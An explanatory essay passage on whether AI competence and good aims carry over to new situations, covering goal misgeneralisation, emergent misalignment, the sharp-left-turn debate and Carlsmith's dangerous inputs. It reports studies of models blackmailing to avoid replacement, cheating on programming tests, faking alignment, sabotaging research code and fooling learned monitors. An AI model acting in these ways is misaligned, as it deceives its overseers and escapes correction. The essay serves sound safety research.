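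Safety work does not always need new ideas. Mozilla has spent the year repairing its Firefox browser with the help of successive Claude models, and one of its engineers says each round has left fewer and subtler bugs. The reviewer of Ruthenis's essay points out that a weak system can be both safe and effective if the task is easy and a catastrophe is very hard to cause. Finding familiar kinds of bugs roughly fits that description. But the reviewer adds that it may sometimes be difficult to find a system strong enough to be useful but too weak to be dangerous.

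Alignment is a harder case, because nobody has a method that experts generally trust to keep a system far more capable than people from acting against people's wishes. A system that can't extrapolate might still find a solution if it only requires combining known techniques in a new way. But if the solution requires a new way of thinking about the problem, only people could supply it, and they might have to do so while AI companies kept making more capable systems.

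In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated researchers, AI systems that do alignment research. They mitigated all ten alignment failures they targeted, each a way in which a model behaved against its developers' intentions. Anthropic attached a caveat to its comparison with human researchers, so the study is better evidence that the automated researchers made progress on these failures than that they outperform people. Such comparisons depend on how much time and computing each side gets and how well each side already knows the problem.

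The result still counts against the idea that a system can't be both harmless and useful for safety research. An automated researcher that reduces a known failure may only need to try familiar remedies and measure which one works, much as AlphaEvolve tries programs and keeps the best. That would be valuable even if it involved no new kind of idea. But mitigating a failure doesn't eliminate it, and somebody could name these failures in advance. Safety researchers also have to find failures that nobody has thought to look for, and a system that could work only with the familiar would help them least with that.

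## Do learned values and safeguards hold in new situations?

The protective argument considers only how a limit on learning would affect an AI system's ability to cause harm. But developers also use training to make a model honest, willing to follow instructions and unwilling to help with dangerous requests. If learned systems are reliable only near their training data, the same limit that would keep a model from inventing a weapon could also cause this good behaviour to fail in unfamiliar situations.

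If learned values or safeguards failed in a new situation, the danger would depend on whether the system's competence failed at the same time. In this table, an "aim" is an outcome that the system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not anything inside the system resembles a human wish.

| | Intended aim carries over | Intended aim does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Competence carries over | Useful work in the new situation | Goal misgeneralisation: skilled pursuit of something the developers did not intend |
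| Competence does not carry over | Breakdown: mistakes on the way to the right outcome | Mistakes on the way to the wrong outcome, which usually achieve little |

People who fear that AI will escape human control mostly worry about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended goal does not. If neither carried over, the system would just be clumsy in those situations, though it could still kill people if it were driving a car.

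### A robotaxi in a flood

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that Waymo filed with the American road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that the floodwater swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had got stuck in high water in the same city sixteen days earlier. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software.

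This looks like a plain breakdown, because the car chose a bad way to reach its destination and nothing suggests that the destination was wrong. The form's field for the cause is blank, so the link to training data is an inference. The inference is reasonable because The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* lists a flooded residential area among the situations that Waymo's cars had never actually encountered.

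Waymo's engineers had already considered floods: two months before the accident, Waymo (2026) published simulated scenes that included a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it. The car also recognised the water, but it drove on. Foreseeing and detecting the danger therefore did not ensure the right response. Nobody outside the company knows whether Waymo had used such scenes to train the software that controlled the car.

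On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive if there was a risk of flooding on faster roads. This kept the cars closer to conditions they handled well while engineers worked on a permanent fix. A company can do this if it owns every car and can check the weather forecast, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list all the situations in which people will use it.

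In June, NHTSA recorded another recall, for 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more from November. One followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions until something blocked the officer from view. The newspaper also reports that Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses, mostly after the company said it had deployed a fix. School buses are common, so a shortage of examples can't explain every failure of this kind.

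Waymo's own data from 170 million miles suggest that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). That average comes almost entirely from ordinary driving, so it can be correct even if the cars do badly in floods.

### The agent that ran past the coin

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a clear case of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to run and jump past monsters and pits to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can train on many of them and then play new ones. In every training level, the coin was at the far right end.

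For the test, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the monsters and crossed the pits in levels it had never played, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end, where there was nothing to collect.

The reward was correct throughout training, but touching the coin and getting to the far end earned exactly the same reward in every level, so either goal was consistent with the data. Marcus's even numbers were ambiguous in the same way. His network wrote a wrong number, whereas the CoinRun agent made a long series of skilful moves towards the wrong place.

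When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the failure became much rarer. The fix is easy, but someone first has to realise that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places. That is obvious in hindsight for a game with one coin, but a model trained to be helpful on millions of conversations may have learned any of several aims that fit them all, such as helping people or winning their approval.

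Language models are easier to direct than CoinRun's agent, which had no way of knowing what a coin was for, because a developer can tell them in plain words to fetch the coin. But a language model also learned from examples to follow instructions, and it may not keep following them in situations unlike those examples.

### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Early in 2026, Tice and colleagues found that models behave worse after training on documents about misbehaving AIs, and better after training on documents about good ones. In March, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on whether this effect survives the training that reasoning models receive.

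The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents, such as news features, textbook chapters and film plots, in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well. A second copy got the same amount of text about AIs that behave badly, and a third got neither. This stage, between pretraining and post-training, is called midtraining. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training, and ended up with similar general abilities.

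| Test | Similarity to the documents | Good-story model compared with bad-story model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about fictional AIs | High | Clearly better |
| Chat | Lower | About the same on most tests |
| Tasks carried out as an agent | Lowest | No significant difference on average |

The chat tests included conversations designed to get a model to deceive the user and a scenario in which it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Some of the agent tasks were programming problems with impossible requirements, such as a running time that no program could achieve, so a model could pass them only by cheating.

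Some of the chat results were odd. The model trained on good stories behaved better in the blackmail scenario, but the model trained on bad stories did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both also scored at least as well as the model trained without stories. OpenAI suggests that either kind of story may have made alignment a more prominent subject for the model.

OpenAI calls the results preliminary and notes that it tried only one kind of document, and perhaps too little of it. The results are partly reassuring, because the influence of the bad stories faded with distance too. The clearest lesson is for testers, since someone who had given these models only the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the good stories worked and been wrong about how the models behaved as agents.

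### Narrow lessons that spread

Training can also change far more than a model's developers intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with code that had security flaws, which it didn't mention. None of the examples expressed an opinion about people or AI.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. It sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers selected and about 6% of the time on a broader set they fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o almost never did.

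In a control experiment, the training data was changed so that the user said they needed flawed code for a class on computer security. The model trained on those examples did not start to misbehave more widely, even though the code was just as insecure, so the flawed code alone did not cause the problem. The original model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly give a user bad code, and in human writing a character who does that tends to be malicious in other ways.

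Later work supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a pattern of activity in such models that they linked to villainous characters in the training text. Strengthening this pattern made a model misbehave, and training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour. A group led by Anna Soligo and Edward Turner found that models learn to be harmful in general more easily than on one topic only. The researchers had to add a penalty during training to keep the bad behaviour narrow. This fits the preference for simple rules that Goldblum and colleagues described, although the simpler rule is more dangerous in this case.

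Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) showed that the effect can arise in more realistic training. They taught models about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test pass without solving the problem, and the models learned to use them. The models then also pretended to be aligned and tried to sabotage a research project's code. Safety training on ordinary chat questions made them behave well in chat, but they still misbehaved when working as agents. Telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of the spread from cheating to other misbehavior.

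If a few thousand bad examples can give a model a generally bad character, good examples might give it a generally good one. OpenAI's stories did not have this effect, but they described the choices of other AIs, while Betley's examples trained the model's own answers. The stories also came before a long period of further training, and Betley's examples came last. Either difference might explain why the effect of the stories faded while the effect of Betley's examples spread to other situations. Researchers can't yet reliably predict from the examples alone how broadly a model will apply what it learns from them.

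### Does competence travel further than good aims?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and planning well from many different tasks, because those lessons work everywhere. Nothing comparable leads it to adopt the aims its developers prefer, since a good planner can pursue almost any aim. He expects that at some point a system will become competent far outside its training and its good behaviour will prove shallow, which he calls the sharp left turn. The new competence may even work against the good behaviour, because most aims are easier to achieve if nobody can switch the system off.

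Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, argues that the way training works is another reason to expect this. Training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions. But it has no error to correct when an aim produces the right behaviour in every training case and the wrong behaviour only in other situations. CoinRun is a small example of this.

Soares's main analogy is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but those ancestors were driven by hunger and sexual desire rather than an explicit wish to spread genes. When people became able to reason abstractly, they went to the Moon and invented contraception. Their competence carried over to new situations, but their behaviour there no longer reliably served to spread their genes.

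Quintin Pope denies that evolution supports the prediction. He argues that humanity rose suddenly because people began to accumulate knowledge by passing it down through culture, whereas most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. AI developers already train their models on humanity's accumulated writing, so the models have no similar untapped source of knowledge. Pope also objects that each generation of people learns its desires afresh in its own surroundings, so human history does not show what happens when a single trained system receives unfamiliar inputs.

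According to Steven Byrnes's review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace go further and argue that evolution has done quite well by its own standard, because people are not extinct, most still want children, and their descendants may one day settle other planets. Beren Millidge argues the reverse of Soares's claim, that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. A model could likewise learn what people want in areas where neither it nor they are competent yet.

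Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for training. He instead imagines a designer called Ev, who built the human brain 100,000 years ago. She gave people a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury, checked that these drives worked well in the Africa of the time, and left. If she came back today, she would find ice cream, video games and hormonal birth control. People still have the drives she gave them, but their inventions created choices she never tested those drives on.

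An AI could surprise its developers in the same way if it could keep producing ideas, select the good ones and build on them without help. Each round would take it further from the situations it was trained on and into ones it had created itself. Experiments would keep correcting its false beliefs, but nothing similar would correct its aims. Byrnes therefore thinks optimists and pessimists disagree partly because optimists tend to picture a system whose every step is checked by a person, while pessimists tend to picture one that runs unsupervised for a long time. He leans towards pessimism because he expects people to build the second kind.

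He also wrote that the models then available could not run this process on their own to any significant degree, and that no AI had yet proved a long-standing conjecture by itself. The second point became outdated in May 2026, when a model disproved the unit distance conjecture without a proof checker to guide it. It is harder to say whether his main claim still holds. Models now select among their own ideas well enough to find such results, but a released model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it can build on a discovery only through notes or further training.

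### What would count as evidence

Soares said in advance that he would not be reassured by models that answer moral questions well. He compares them to chimps, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do but would be no more likely to adopt the "aim" of evolution if they became cleverer. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so might systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not specify the levels. He expects little new evidence before it is too late and admits that sceptics are likely to stay sceptical until then, which makes his claim very hard to test.

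A weaker version of Soares's claim is easier to test. Developers could apply the same safety training to a series of increasingly capable models and give each one unfamiliar kinds of work. If the later models did the work better but broke their instructions more often, that would support Soares. If their behaviour improved along with their abilities, without new safety examples for the new work, that would support his opponents.

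Results so far are mixed. Anthropic's chat training did not carry over to agent tasks, which fits Soares's account. But in OpenAI's midtraining experiment, behaviour improved on every chat test except blackmail during reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, even though this stage included no safety training. Neither experiment involved a system that develops new knowledge unsupervised for months, and Byrnes argues that we can't determine what such a system would do by observing today's models.

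### The first real opportunity

Even a long series of tests would leave out the most important case, in which an AI has a genuine chance to escape human control. Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), calls inputs that give an AI this chance dangerous and all other inputs safe. Developers can test a model on safe inputs as often as they like, but not on dangerous ones, because a failed test might itself be a catastrophe. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

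More tests help little here, because they measure only how rarely a model fails on inputs like those tested. Testers can stage an opportunity, such as a fake password to a bank's computers, but a capable model may notice that it differs from a real one. Recent Claude models already say they suspect they are being tested.

Carlsmith doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He points out that he is confident his best friend would not kill him, although the friend has never had a safe chance to try, and that engineers landed people on the Moon at the first attempt. He also notes that an AI only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not every conceivable one. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that its motives don't have to resemble human ones as long as they lead to safe behaviour in those cases.

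It is harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations than how a friend will, for several reasons. Developers may be unable to tell whether a complicated action was good, and they may accidentally reward lies they fail to detect. Even when they can recognise good behaviour, they may be unable to get the system to produce it reliably. They also can't set up some relevant situations, such as a world in which someone has already cured cancer. The system may deliberately mislead its testers, who understand little of what happens inside it. Greater ability also leaves fewer safe inputs, because even a conversation with a system that is very good at manipulation or hacking could be dangerous.

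Carlsmith's outline of a solution has four steps:

1. Get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and check accurately that it does.
2. Make sure that it is not faking this behaviour to mislead its developers.
3. Study how its behaviour changes between different kinds of safe input, until there is good reason to be confident about the dangerous ones.
4. Give it instructions that rule out catastrophic actions.

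He thinks the fourth step is easier than the others, which he says need major scientific progress that he hopes AI will speed up. He is optimistic about how much researchers can learn from behaviour alone, because they can run the same model on a very wide range of inputs and change one detail at a time, which no psychologist can do with a person. OpenAI's midtraining study is a modest example of the third step, since it followed one intervention from quiz questions to chat and then to agent tasks.

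However, the third step is also an extrapolation. It uses changes between safe situations to predict the effect of a change from safe to dangerous, and it fails if a real chance of power affects the system in a way that none of the other changes did. If the second step succeeds, the system at least won't be trying to hide such an effect. Carlsmith also points out that a first success would be evidence for the method, but each more capable system would bring new dangerous inputs and require another extrapolation.

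### Systems that notice when their concepts break

Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, wants systems to handle part of this problem themselves. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview, he calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal stop fitting the world. This happened in physics when relativity replaced Newton's physics and physicists had to work out what "energy" should mean in the new theory. He uses "concept extrapolation" to mean extending the old concept sensibly to the new situation.

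His example is an AI that learns from pictures of people. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, and every other face has the word "sad". The AI gets a reward for the happy pictures. As long as the face and the word always agree, it doesn't matter which one the reward refers to. Once the AI gains the ability to change the writing, it can earn its reward by putting "happy" on a picture of someone miserable.

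Armstrong proposes that the AI detect when the two features no longer occur together and list several possible meanings of its reward, such as "smiling faces" and "the word happy". It could then ask people which one they meant. In CoinRun, if the coin were in the middle of a level, such an agent would detect that "touch the coin" and "reach the end" now lead to different places, and stop to ask which goal was intended.

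One difficulty is that a learned label can be extended to new situations in many ways. Armstrong describes pictures with one handwritten digit above another, in which the two digits always match during training. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but every curve of every digit would also work as a feature, so there are hundreds of ways to extend the label. His group's answer is to use new, unlabelled pictures to find which features actually vary separately. If the AI sees many pictures with a 0 above a 1, it is worth asking whether the label depends on the top digit or the bottom one.

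Moral concepts are harder to extend to new situations. Armstrong regards the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a successful extrapolation, even though the people who wrote the phrase did not intend it. He doesn't claim that every concept has one correct extension, and he accepts that some cases will have too many possible extensions, with consequences too serious to risk choosing the wrong one. Armstrong says that no theory shows his approach must succeed or must fail, and that researchers will mostly have to find out by experiment.

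The approach also depends on the system detecting that something has changed, and ordinary models give no warning. Yousefzadeh's *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) examined models for several social applications and found that they extrapolate often and "without notice". For instance, a medical model may recommend a treatment for a patient older than anyone in its training data without marking the case as unusual. Even when a system detects a change, pausing may not be enough. The robotaxi in San Antonio detected the flood, but it would have needed to treat uncertainty as a reason to stop.

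Developers also rely on learned monitors, which are models that read another model's actions or reasoning and flag anything suspicious. Because a monitor also learns from examples, it may miss misbehaviour that resembles none of them. A situation that is new to the model is often new to the monitor, so both may fail at once. If developers train a model to satisfy a monitor, the training can reward behaviour that the monitor wrongly approves, much as a search for designs exploits errors in a surrogate model.
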